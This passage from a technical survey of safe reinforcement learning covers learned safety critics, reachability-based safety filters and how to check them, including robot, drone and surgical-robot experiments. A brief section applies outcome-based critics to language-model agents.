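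The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because the default safety discount is 0.7. A failure that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1. Seven steps is short compared with the four-legged robot's episodes, which can last up to 500 steps.

### Recovery RL: a separate policy for getting out of trouble

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of critic but splits control between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy is trained only to lower the critic's score. Whenever the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

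Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from a set of recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at random positions and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided the gripper towards its target and added noise when it got close, so that it often knocked something over. The recordings don't have to show the robot doing the task.

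When the recovery policy steps in, the program records the result as if the task policy's own proposal had caused it. This teaches the task policy what its proposals lead to in practice. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed its task.

The tests covered six simulated tasks and one on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot. Using camera images, the robot had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The main measure was the ratio of successes to failures, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot. The methods compared in simulation included SQRL, which was given the same recorded failures.

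A ratio like this can improve a lot even if the number of successes doesn't increase. The competing methods often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but failed far more often. On the task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics did well, and much better than one that followed the critic.

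Performance dropped sharply without the recorded failures. It dropped much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning during the task. For one block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, although the main experiments used 20,000.

The next table covers the version without a learned model. The fourth column, calculated from the discount and threshold, gives the shortest distance at which an inevitable failure would score below the threshold.

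| Task | Recorded steps (failures among them) | Discount, threshold | A certain failure passes from | Failures that happened with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | 0.5, 0.15 | 3 steps away | 83% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | 0.65, 0.1 | 6 steps away | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 (363) | 0.75, 0.25 | 5 steps away | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 (896) | 0.85, 0.35 | 7 steps away | 55% |
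| Surgical robot | 6,000 (649) | 0.55, 0.05 | 6 steps away | 0% |

In the first three tasks, the critic usually raised the alarm before a failure, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that late alarms would produce the same pattern. Because the critic looks only a short way ahead, late alarms could plausibly explain many of these failures. On the surgical robot, the problem was the critic, which gave no alarm before the failures. The researchers suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could be used to call a human supervisor.

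They kept the discount low because raising it too far makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. A higher discount carries information about failures further back, but beyond a certain point the high scores spread across too much of the state space.

SQRL and Recovery RL both train a task policy, so only their safety components leave out reward, and reward still affects these indirectly through the task policy. The safety value assumes the safest possible behaviour, whereas these critics estimate the risk of failure if the current system, including the task policy, keeps acting. If the task policy is reckless, a state that a careful controller could easily survive can get a high score. Discounting lowers the score, so the two effects work in opposite directions, and a threshold tuned for one task policy may not suit another.

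### A yes-or-no critic with no discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount and let the critic take only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe:

b(s, a) = c + (1 − c) min b(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the next action a′, so an action scores 1 only if failure is unavoidable after it. An action that makes failure certain scores 1 whether the failure is 100 steps away or one. In exchange, Castellano and colleagues go back to assuming deterministic dynamics and allow only a finite list of actions.

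Without a discount, the update isn't a contraction. If one guess scores every state 0 and another scores every state 1, an update changes the first to 1 in the failure set and leaves the second unchanged. The two still differ by 1 at every state outside the failure set, so the largest difference between them hasn't shrunk.

Like the undiscounted worst-margin equation, this one has a solution that marks every state as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues call this solution spurious and prove that every other solution marks some set of states as safe, with two properties:

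- From any state in the set, the system can stay in the set forever without failing. Any policy that avoids the actions scored 1 will do this.
- No state outside the set can get into it. If some action led in, the equation would score that action 0, and the state would belong to the set after all.

None of these other solutions marks a doomed state as safe, but they can mark safe states as unsafe. For example, a robot might start in either of two sealed rooms, both of which contain places where it can stay safe. Marking both rooms correctly solves the equation, but so does marking one correctly and the whole of the other as unsafe. If the robot can get from any safe state in a room to any other, a solution marks either all of that room's safe states as safe or none of them.

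To avoid the spurious solution, Castellano and colleagues give the learner examples that they already know to be safe, such as a pendulum balanced almost upright. These examples keep the label 0 throughout training, so a critic that marks everything as unsafe can't fit the data. The learner then collects experience by choosing at random among the actions that the critic currently marks as safe, and uses the equation to work out which of the stored actions were unsafe. It trains the critic until the critic gets every label right, recomputes the labels with the new critic, and repeats until the labels stop changing.

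Known-safe data rules out the spurious solution only in states from which that data can be reached. In the two-room case, data from the first room doesn't rule it out in the second. The program also checks the equation only on stored steps, so the proof about exact solutions doesn't automatically cover the trained network.

The small experiment used a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with two state variables and five possible torques. The learned safe region lay inside the one computed by a numerical solver, and there were fewer failures during training than with the 2019 discounted equation at γ = 0.9999. After training, almost all runs were safe. The discounted critic matched this only with a cautious threshold that left fewer actions to choose from.

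### Reaching a target with a limit on risk

When outcomes are random, the reach-avoid problem is to maximise the probability of reaching the target while keeping the probability of ever failing below some limit. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, solve this without a discount. In their model, a system that enters the target or the failure set stays there. Over an endless run, the expected share of time it spends in the target therefore equals the probability of reaching it, and the same goes for failure. When the number of states is finite, a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) can handle these long-run averages exactly.

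The best policy may need memory. A stationary policy uses the same action, or the same odds for each action, every time the system is in a given state. Omidi and colleagues show that this can be a serious limitation, using an example with a start state, a target state and a failure state. At the start, the system can wait or gamble. In one version, each gamble has an 8% chance of reaching the target, a 2% chance of failure and a 90% chance of changing nothing.

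A stationary policy that gambles at all, however rarely, will eventually either reach the target, with probability 80%, or fail, with probability 20%. If the limit on failure is 16%, the only stationary policy allowed is to wait forever, which never reaches the target. But the system could decide at random once, at the start, to gamble until the end with probability 0.8 and wait forever otherwise. It would then fail 16% of the time and reach the target 64% of the time. If the gamble goes wrong only 1% of the time and the limit is just below 1%, the same method reaches the target 98% of the time, while any permitted stationary policy still never reaches it.

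In general, one random switch between two stationary policies is enough. Pure avoidance needs only one stationary policy, which gives the highest chance of staying safe from every starting state. A fallback policy can therefore ignore the past without reducing that chance, as long as the state contains everything relevant to the future.

The gains were smaller in a more realistic test, in which a ship crosses a windy river to a port and can anchor permanently in shallow water. Omidi and colleagues compared the switching policy with a stationary policy built from the same solution. Where the two differed, switching raised the chance of reaching port by between 0.27% and 16% in relative terms. The largest gain was from 13.8% to 16.0%, with a required safety level of about 93%. In this difficult environment, a strict safety requirement made the ship much less likely to reach port. With no effective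 limit on risk, it reached port 67% of the time and was lost 33% of the time. When it had to stay safe 95% of the time, it reached port in only 8% of runs and anchored in 87%.

They also checked Akametalu and colleagues' discounted worst-margin method on a pendulum with random disturbances. With a discount equivalent to γ ≈ 0.99 per step, the computed safe set extended slightly beyond the set of states that can stay safe with certainty, and with γ ≈ 0.97 it extended further. The exact method still needs a grid. This pendulum has only two state variables, but the linear program covered about 3.3 million combinations of state and action.

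In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) replace the grid with a neural network and set a time limit. They add the remaining time to the state and freeze the system once it enters the target or the failure set. The only reward is 1 at the final step if the system is in the target. Each run earns either 0 or 1, so the expected return equals the probability of reaching the target safely in time. The method needs no discount and works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For pure avoidance, the reward is 1 if the system is still outside the failure set when time runs out.

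A critic trained on a sound equation can still be inaccurate. Hoshino and Nakahira first train with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and then gradually add a penalty for violating the differential equation that the true probability satisfies. On a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, TD3 alone found a near-optimal policy in all ten runs but estimated the probabilities less accurately than the combined method. Training on the differential equation alone failed in six of ten runs, settling on nearly trivial functions that almost satisfied the equation. The combined method found a near-optimal policy in every run and was about as accurate as the successful runs of the equation-only method.

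In the harder test, a simulated car had to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The problem had eight state variables, including the remaining time. The researchers compared each critic's estimates with how often the car succeeded in repeated simulations. The mean squared error was 0.059 for the combined method, against 0.064 and 0.066 for two versions of TD3. Even the combined method's estimates were typically off by about 24 percentage points, which is too much for a critic that has to enforce a failure limit of a few per cent.

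## Specifying the unsafe set and training on the hardest states

A critic can only learn to avoid what someone has marked as failure. One formula is enough to define failure for the point with brakes. Spilling sweets from an open bag is harder to specify, because a robot that works from camera images has no measurement to put into a formula. The designer also chooses where training runs start, which affects how much of the safe set the learner discovers.

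### From formulas to labelled images

Designers usually write the margin by hand when they can measure the quantities that determine safety. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulate a four-legged robot and count it as a failure if any corner of the torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. The height of the lowest corner minus 0.1 metres would serve as a margin, and a simulator gives that height exactly.

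*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) specifies the unsafe set with labeled examples instead of a formula. The method starts with a world model, a neural network trained on recorded camera images and robot actions. One part of the network compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A person then labels the recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier learns to predict these labels from the latent states.

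The classifier's output g replaces the margin. In training, each safe image adds max{0, δ − g} to the error and each failure image adds max{0, δ + g}, where δ is a positive constant. The error is zero when every safe image scores at least δ and every failure image scores at most −δ. The critic and the fallback policy then learn from the world model's predictions, using the discounted safety Bellman equation, so they need no further real spills.

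This margin contains less information than a distance. Training stops raising a safe image's score once it reaches δ, so a near miss can score the same as a state far from failure. If the score stays at δ until failure and then drops to −δ, the problem becomes the chain from the discussion of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to fail looks safe if the failure is at least 69 steps away, which is 4.6 seconds at the 15 steps a second of Nakamura and colleagues' real robot.

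The first test of the method used a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car has to steer around a circular obstacle at constant speed. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. Of the states that a grid solver marked as unsafe, the image-based critic misclassified about 1% as safe, compared with 5% for a critic with access to the car's exact position. The image-based critic also misclassified more of the safe states as unsafe, about 3% against 1%. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, compared with 246 for the other critic.

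In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a margin based on collisions would have been wrong. In one failed run, the classifier's score turned negative only at step 28, the last step, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

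The table gives results from 50 runs of each controller. The comparison includes an SQRL-style critic, which estimates the probability of failure. Nakamura and colleagues trained it in the same world model, without the task policy.

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
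| With SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL filter knocked over blocks about as rarely as the latent filter, but it hardly ever finished the task. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that SQRL is very sensitive to its threshold. Their own filter also has a threshold, but the comparison includes only one setting, in which the filter took over when the predicted safety value fell to 0.4 rather than 0.

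A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 careful demonstrations and 150 demonstrations that spilled. A task policy that had learned a bad grip spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter also didn't interfere with a good task policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

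### One critic for several robots

The margin can be calculated rather than learned even when the state is latent. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train in a simulator, where they can calculate the margin as the smallest signed distance between a drink carton and the robot or anything it is holding. They approximate the robot with spheres and the carton with a box, so the margin can turn negative before the two touch. The critic works from camera images, depth measurements and the robot's joint positions and velocities.

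The aim is a single critic for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot and drive another's elbow into an obstacle, so the critic must account for the whole body. The latent state has one entry for each moving part of the arms, combining that part's position and velocity with information about the scene around it. The same network scores every entry, and the critic outputs a smooth approximation of the lowest score. Because the number of entries can vary, the critic works for arms with six or seven joints.

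Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five. They put the carton in the path of a planner that ignored it, and without the filter the robots hit it in 64.1% of runs. With the filter, the rate fell to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the robot left out. Task success also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the robot left out. When the Piper was left out of training, it collided more often with the filter (56.0%) than without it (51.6%). Training on four robots instead of one reduced collisions on unfamiliar robots from 54.4% to 49.8%, a small gain given that results varied by about 8 percentage points between trained models.

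The low discount factor may be one reason so many collisions remain. With γ = 0.9 and 25 steps a second, an event one second away gets only about 7% of the weight of an immediate one. A full calculation takes 73 milliseconds on the hardware used, but the control steps are 40 milliseconds apart. A simulator can pause during the calculation, but a real robot would need a faster computer or a slower control loop.

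### Collecting failures in a digital copy

Labels require examples of failure, which on a real robot means accidents. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) instead collect failures in a digital copy of the robot's workspace, which they build from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran an existing task policy in the copy about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and the policy failed in about 40% of the runs.

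Their margin combines three scores: whether the target object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations the policy learned from, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A small network learns how much to weight each score at each stage of the task, using the success or failure of whole runs as labels. A negative margin therefore means that the grasp will probably fail. This covers failures that aren't accidents, but it misses some accidents, because none of the three scores would fall if the arm were about to knock over a glass beside the target.

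The critic predicts the worst future margin under the existing policy, not under the safest possible one.

### Failure sets for language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same mathematics to agents built on language models. They define failure by what an agent's text causes in the world, whereas most existing safeguards classify the text itself and block anything that looks harmful. For a shopping agent, the failure set might contain every bank balance below the user's monthly living costs, and the margin would be the balance minus that amount. A series of purchases can then end in failure even if none of them looks harmful on its own.

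The agent's actions are strings of text, which the environment converts into physical actions. For example, "steer left" becomes a turning rate. The latent state encodes the recent history of observations and actions. A language model trained with the discounted safety equation provides both the critic and a fallback policy, which replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. The fallback is needed because a system that only blocks unsafe actions would let a car heading for an obstacle crash. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, critics trained on outcomes detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than safeguards trained on text.

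### Hazards missing from the specification

A filter does not protect against a hazard that its margin leaves out, and its fallback policy may even steer towards that hazard. Suppose the designer of the point with brakes forgets the right-hand wall and uses the distance to the left-hand wall, g = 1 + p, as the margin. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the true safety value is 0.18, but the calculated value is 1.5, because the margin never falls if the point keeps moving right. A fallback policy that always moves to the successor with the highest value would accelerate into the forgotten wall. The *CrossSafe* margin depends only on the distance to the carton, so the fallback policy is not penalized for sweeping a bowl off the table to avoid the carton.

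A filter can also fail when the unsafe set is specified correctly but the world model is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues tested their Skittles filter on other bags by replaying a recorded motion that was known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red bag on an unfamiliar black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer, although with the classic M&Ms it started to intervene shortly before the spill, too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the bags as similar, but the part of the model that predicts motion had not been trained on data showing how a stiffer bag behaves.

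Missing actions had the opposite effect. When the world model for the simulated car learned only from runs that went straight or turned left, the critic marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This shrank the car's safe set, but the error was on the cautious side. Missing failures are more dangerous, because the world model needs some unsafe outcomes in its training data before it can predict them. If a designer notices a missing hazard, adding it generally means retraining the critic.

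### Why training neglects rare savable states

Even if the unsafe set is specified perfectly, the objective in ordinary training differs slightly from finding the largest safe set. The safe set includes every savable state, however unusual, but reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the starting states the designer supplies, so unusual states have little influence.

Suppose 1% of starting states need a difficult manoeuvre and the learner uses the 0-or-−1 signal. A policy that fails in all of these states and succeeds everywhere else has an average return of −0.01, which is close to perfect. If each update uses 1,000 runs, only about ten start in states where the policy still fails.

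Difficult states also need more data, which So and colleagues illustrate with chains of states where a single wrong action ends the run in failure. Longer chains give a noisier learning signal, so a program that samples all chains equally learns the longest one most slowly.

An adversary that always picks the starting state where the current policy does worst is a remedy only if every available start is savable. In the point-with-brakes example, the adversary could keep choosing p = 0.9 and v = 2, where every policy crashes. The worst-case return is then −1 for all policies, so it gives the learner no signal to brake rather than accelerate. In an example from So and colleagues, a driving adversary always chooses an extreme snowstorm and a high speed, and the car learns nothing about driving in good weather. Restricting the adversary to savable starts would fix this, but finding those starts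 is the original problem.

### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), a method from So and colleagues, learns the policy and the set of savable starts together. A start can include the weather or the strength of the brakes as well as the initial state. FGE assumes deterministic dynamics, so a single safe run proves that a start is savable, but a failed run doesn't rule it out because a better policy might have succeeded.

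FGE therefore keeps a permanent list of the starts from which any policy has stayed safe during training. It trains a classifier on a mixture of this list, where every start has the label "savable", and recent runs, which have their actual outcomes as labels. For a given start, the ideal classifier's output is

(αD + (1 − α)ρs) / (αD + (1 − α)ρ)

where α is the share of training examples that come from the list, D is how often the start appears in samples from the list, ρ is how often it appears in recent runs, and s is the fraction of those recent runs that stayed safe.

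For an impossible start, D and s are both zero, so the output is zero. For a start that an earlier policy survived but the current one always fails, the output is 0.5 when α = 0.5 and D = ρ. With the same α, the output is 0.75 if the start is three times as common in the list as in recent runs. The classifier can therefore keep marking a start as savable after the policy no longer can save it. These are properties of the ideal classifier, and a trained network can make mistakes. If the runs are too short, the list can also include unsafe starts, since a run that stops just before a crash counts as safe.

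The program draws its training starts from three sources:

- The base distribution is the designer's original choice, which keeps every start possible.
- The exploration distribution contains starts that the classifier currently marks as unsavable. If the policy survives one of them, that start joins the list.
- The rehearsal distribution contains starts that are known to be savable but on which the policy was doing badly. At each iteration, a second network predicts how the current policy will do on the starts in the list, and the program adds the worst one to a buffer.

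The policy trains on the whole rehearsal buffer. If it trained only on the latest worst case in the buffer, fixing one weakness could bring back another, and training could cycle between them. The theory behind this step guarantees convergence for simpler problems, but So and colleagues say that convergence can't yet be proved for neural networks.

During exploration, the program keeps running from impossible starts, where no policy can avoid the unsafe states, because they score zero, the same as starts that are possible but still unsolved. If most of the unsolved starts are impossible, most of this effort is wasted.

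### What the coverage gain measures

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing starts, all using the same learning algorithm and the same 0-or-−1 signal. They report that FGE covers over 50% more of the difficult starts than the best existing method. Their abstract describes the tests as tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but only two of the main environments use it. The others are a simple falling game, a driving problem and a fixed-wing aircraft simulator. Further tests use a lunar lander with camera images.

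A start counts as difficult if uniform sampling never solved it in any training run but at least one other method did. The 50% figure covers only these starts, not the whole safe set. FGE also solved nearly 100% of the starts that any method had solved, but the true number of savable starts is unknown, so this score doesn't account for any that every method missed.

The training records help explain the improvement. In one MuJoCo task, a one-legged hopping robot must avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. FGE learned to handle flat ground early, stopped exploring there and eventually spent a third of its samples on the gap, where it learned not to fall through. A competing method, which favours starting states where several value estimates disagree, did not concentrate on the gap and kept failing there. In the driving task, FGE learned to overtake through a tight space,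 a situation that uniform sampling almost never produces.

Removing the exploration distribution greatly reduced coverage of difficult starts. Without rehearsal, training became unstable and the policy failed from starts that a policy trained with uniform sampling could solve. An adversary that picked the worst start without checking whether it was savable had a similar weakness. It found the second-largest number of difficult starts in three of the five main environments but was consistently the worst at keeping the easy ones.

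### Training against a disturbance

An adversary can also act at every step, as the worst-case gusts do in reachability analysis. The safety equation then becomes

V(s) = min{g(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′)}

where d is the disturbance, such as a push or a modelling error, and s′ depends on both a and d. The minimum comes after the maximum, so the disturbance can respond to the controller's action. The value is the lowest margin that the controller can guarantee against every disturbance within a set limit.

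Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published a learned version in 2023, called ISAACS ("iterative soft adversarial actor-critic for safety"). Oh and colleagues build on this approach and train three networks: a critic, a controller and a disturbance policy. The critic scores each combination of state, action and disturbance using the discounted form of the equation above. The controller learns actions that raise the score, while the disturbance policy learns pushes that lower it.

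The disturbance policy learns faster than the controller, so the controller always trains against something close to the worst response. For a successor to ISAACS called MAGICS, Wang, Hu and colleagues proved that this kind of training converges to a local equilibrium. Neither side can then gain from a small change, but a very different pattern of pushes might still do more harm.

After this training, the disturbance policy can exploit the final controller, but a safety filter also has to evaluate actions that the controller would never take. Oh and colleagues therefore train the disturbance policy further, on states and actions from controllers saved during several separate training runs. The policy can then immediately produce a harmful push for any proposed action, so the filter does not have to search through all possible pushes.

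On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set almost matched the exact one from a grid solver. The larger test used the simulated four-legged robot, which has 36 state variables. The disturbance could push anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons. While walking forward under the learned attack, the robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter and in 38% with a filter that switched to the fallback policy at the last moment. It stayed safe in all 50 runs with a filter that made smaller corrections earlier.

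Both filters relied on adversarial training, and the comparison includes no critic trained without an adversary. The gap between 38% and 100% is therefore more informative about how a filter should intervene than about the value of an adversary. The attack was a learned policy, so the 100% result applies to that attack and not to every possible push of 50 newtons.

The limit on the disturbance matters as much as the choice of starting states does in FGE. If gusts could accelerate the point with brakes by more than 1, they would overpower its controls. Failure would then be unavoidable from every state, and training would again favor no policy over another.

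### Disturbances in a latent state

Latent critics also need to be robust to disturbances. When the world model's predictions are random, Nakamura and colleagues' equation averages the safety value over the possible next states, so good outcomes can mask a dangerous one. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with an adversary. The adversary's limit is hard to set because the numbers in a latent state have no physical units, unlike wind speed, which a designer can bound.

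The LUCID method lets the adversary change the world model's prediction of the next latent state, within two limits. First, the altered prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. LUCID sets this limit using recorded runs that the world model hasn't trained on, so that in 99% of runs the real outcome stays within the limit at every step. Second, the resulting state must resemble states in the training data, according to a test calibrated in the same way. Without this requirement, the adversary could invent physically impossible failures.

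Seo and Bajcsy checked both limits on a simulated car with a known safe set. The steering randomly reversed direction in one version, and the car drifted sideways or along its path in the other.

| Critic | Reversed steering: unsafe states called safe | Reversed steering: safe states called unsafe | Drift: unsafe states called safe | Drift: safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over predictions | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
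| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID with half the divergence limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| LUCID with twice the divergence limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| LUCID without the resemblance test | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

An adversary with too little freedom was no better than averaging when the steering reversed, and only slightly better under drift. Giving it too much freedom caused up to three quarters of the safe states to be classified as unsafe.

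Excessive pessimism didn't guarantee safety either. In a simulated task, an arm had to slide one block onto another without knowing its mass or friction. One task policy had safety failures in 54% of runs, both on its own and with a filter that used average predictions. With LUCID, that fell to 19%, and the policy's success rate rose from 44% to 73%. Without the resemblance test, the filter kept the policy from ever finishing the task, and 43% of runs still had safety failures.

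Seo and Bajcsy also tested LUCID on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They varied the friction by putting different tapes on the spatula. The filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The calibration assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, so it would not cover an object that behaves as differently as the M&M bags did.

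## How accurate learned safe sets are, and how they are checked

If a safety critic classifies a doomed state as safe, a filter that relies on it lets the task policy continue until nothing can prevent the failure. The opposite error, classifying a savable state as doomed, makes the filter intervene unnecessarily. For the point with brakes, accepting p = 0.5 and v = 1.2 leads to a crash, while rejecting p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 only makes the point brake early. Jang and Xiao (2026) also note in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that wrongly rejecting a state reduces performance, whereas wrongly accepting one is the error a safety monitor is meant to prevent.

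Theory doesn't establish how often a trained critic makes either mistake, so someone has to check the finished critic. Ganai and colleagues point out that even when a method provably converges, a network can forget what it learned earlier, which makes safety hard to guarantee after limited training.

### Measured error rates

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared their critics' predictions with what happened when the learned policy ran from the same states. The critics solve reach-avoid problems, so a "success" requires reaching the target as well as avoiding unsafe states. The cars drive at constant speed, and the policy controls only their steering.

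| System | State variables | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns tightly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns widely | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game between two cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The dangerous error had the higher rate in all four systems. Discounting makes a reach-avoid critic more cautious, so these errors must come from imperfect learning.

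These rates compare the critic's predictions with the learned policy's outcomes, not with the true safe set. Some false successes may be states from which a better policy could avoid failure. This makes no difference for a safety filter, because the learned policy is the one that would take over.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* reports a new test of the 2021 method on a harder problem with ten state variables, in which two cars going in opposite directions must pass a stranded vehicle. The problem was designed so that success was possible from every starting state. The critic predicted success from 99.97% of these states, but the policy succeeded from 3.5%.

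They also ran ISAACS, the adversarial method described above, on systems with 40 and 80 state variables whose structure allows an exact solution. With 40 variables, ISAACS classified 23% of the unsafe states and 24% of the safe ones as safe, so its output carried almost no information about which states were safe. With 80 variables, the figures were 26% and 21%. The researchers' own method misclassified about 2% of the unsafe states and less than 0.1% of the safe ones. They used the official ISAACS code and tuned it, but its developers might have gotten better results.

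On a real machine, some of the error comes from the simulator. Chen and colleagues also trained a critic on the recorded outcomes of the humanoid's runs. They treat this critic as an ideal that is rarely available in practice. In simulation, it classified 0.1% of the doomed states as safe on flat ground and 2% with obstacles. On the real robot, the figures were 20% when they pushed it and 23% when they threw balls at it. Their λ-Reachability critic also classified 20% as safe when they pushed the robot, so a better learning rule would probably have helped little in that test.

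### What a low error rate can hide

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* includes a test in which a drone with 13 state variables must fly through a gate. From most randomly chosen starting states, the drone cannot stay safe, because gravity will push it past its limit on vertical speed. One of the methods compared in the test is DeepReachMPC, which uses a planner to help train a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The fourth column below is calculated from the published averages.

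| Method | Failing starts classified as safe | All starts classified as safe | Share of these from which the policy failed | All starts verified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 1.95% | 2.06% | about 94% | 0% |
| ISAACS | 67.7% | 67.7% | 100% | 0% |
| The new method | 0.14% | 3.73% | about 3.5% | 3.65% |

DeepReachMPC wrongly classified as safe only 1.95% of the starts from which its policy failed. But the policy failed from more than 99% of all starts, so these errors far outnumbered the starts it correctly classified as safe. Anyone relying on the critic to approve a state needs the figure in the fourth column.

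An error rate can also be misleadingly high. In the two-car problem, the new method failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs. Its critic had predicted success for every start, so it missed all 286 failures, an error rate of 100% among failed runs.

### Checking by simulation

A filter can run an experiment instead of trusting the critic. Hsu and colleagues treat the critic as an "untrusted oracle", which supplies a policy but doesn't get to decide whether a state is safe. The check has three steps:

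1. Copy the state into a simulator.
2. Run the learned fallback policy from there.
3. Accept the state only if the simulated run succeeds.

The filter checks a proposed action by simulating that action and then the fallback policy. The same check can run while a task policy is still learning.

If the simulator is exact and the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the real run will match the simulated one, so there are no false successes, however bad the critic is. A bad critic still produces a bad policy, which fails from states where a better one could succeed, so the critic's errors now reduce only performance. For the two cars, false successes fell from 6.6% and 7.9% to zero, and the remaining false failures were 4.8% and 2.5%.

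A pure avoidance run has no natural end, unlike a reach-avoid run, which ends when the system reaches the target. A ten-second simulation therefore shows only that the system stays safe for ten seconds, unless it finishes in a state already known to be safe. For example, the point with brakes can stay at rest once it stops, so a run in which it stops between the walls without hitting them shows that it can stay safe indefinitely.

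False successes can occur again if the simulator is inexact. Suppose the simulated point brakes at strength 1 but the real one manages only 0.9. Starting from p = 0.5 and v = 0.97, the simulated point stops at 0.97, just short of the wall, while the real one would need until 1.02, which is past the wall. From p = 0.5, every speed between 0.95 and 1 becomes a false success. A designer who knew the size of the error could remove these by rejecting any simulated run whose margin falls below 0.05. Hsu and colleagues expect far fewer false successes than with the critic alone, even when the simulator has small errors.

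The simulation also needs an assumption about what other agents will do. In the pursuit game, the simulated defender followed its own learned policy. Hsu and colleagues then tried 59,049 sequences of defender actions against the learned attacker. In 33% of the sampled starting states that the simulation had classified as successes for the attacker, at least one sequence defeated the attacker. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker when it could have won by blocking the attacker's path to the target.

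### What a random sample can prove

Nobody can simulate every state in a region, but testing a random sample can show with high confidence that most of the region is safe. If the policy failed from more than 1% of the region, the chance of 688 random starts all succeeding would be below 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about one in a thousand. So 688 successes in a row give 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the region is unsafe.

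By the same arithmetic, a short test with no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports no collisions in 50 simulated runs of a race car with a learned filter, and none in ten laps by a physical model car. If the runs and laps are independent, these results rule out, at 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 6% per run in simulation and 26% per lap on the physical car.

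Usually some of the sampled runs fail, and the designer has to shrink the claimed set. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a technique that turns the errors in a sample into a bound on future errors. It finds a threshold δ such that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states with learned values above δ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) then subtracts δ from the learned value, so that zero marks the edge of the smaller set. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025), which uses a similar correction, notes that too small a margin allows violations, while too large a margin makes the controller needlessly cautious. The last column of the drone table comes from a test of this kind, with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰. For DeepReachMPC and ISAACS, no part of the learned set passed.

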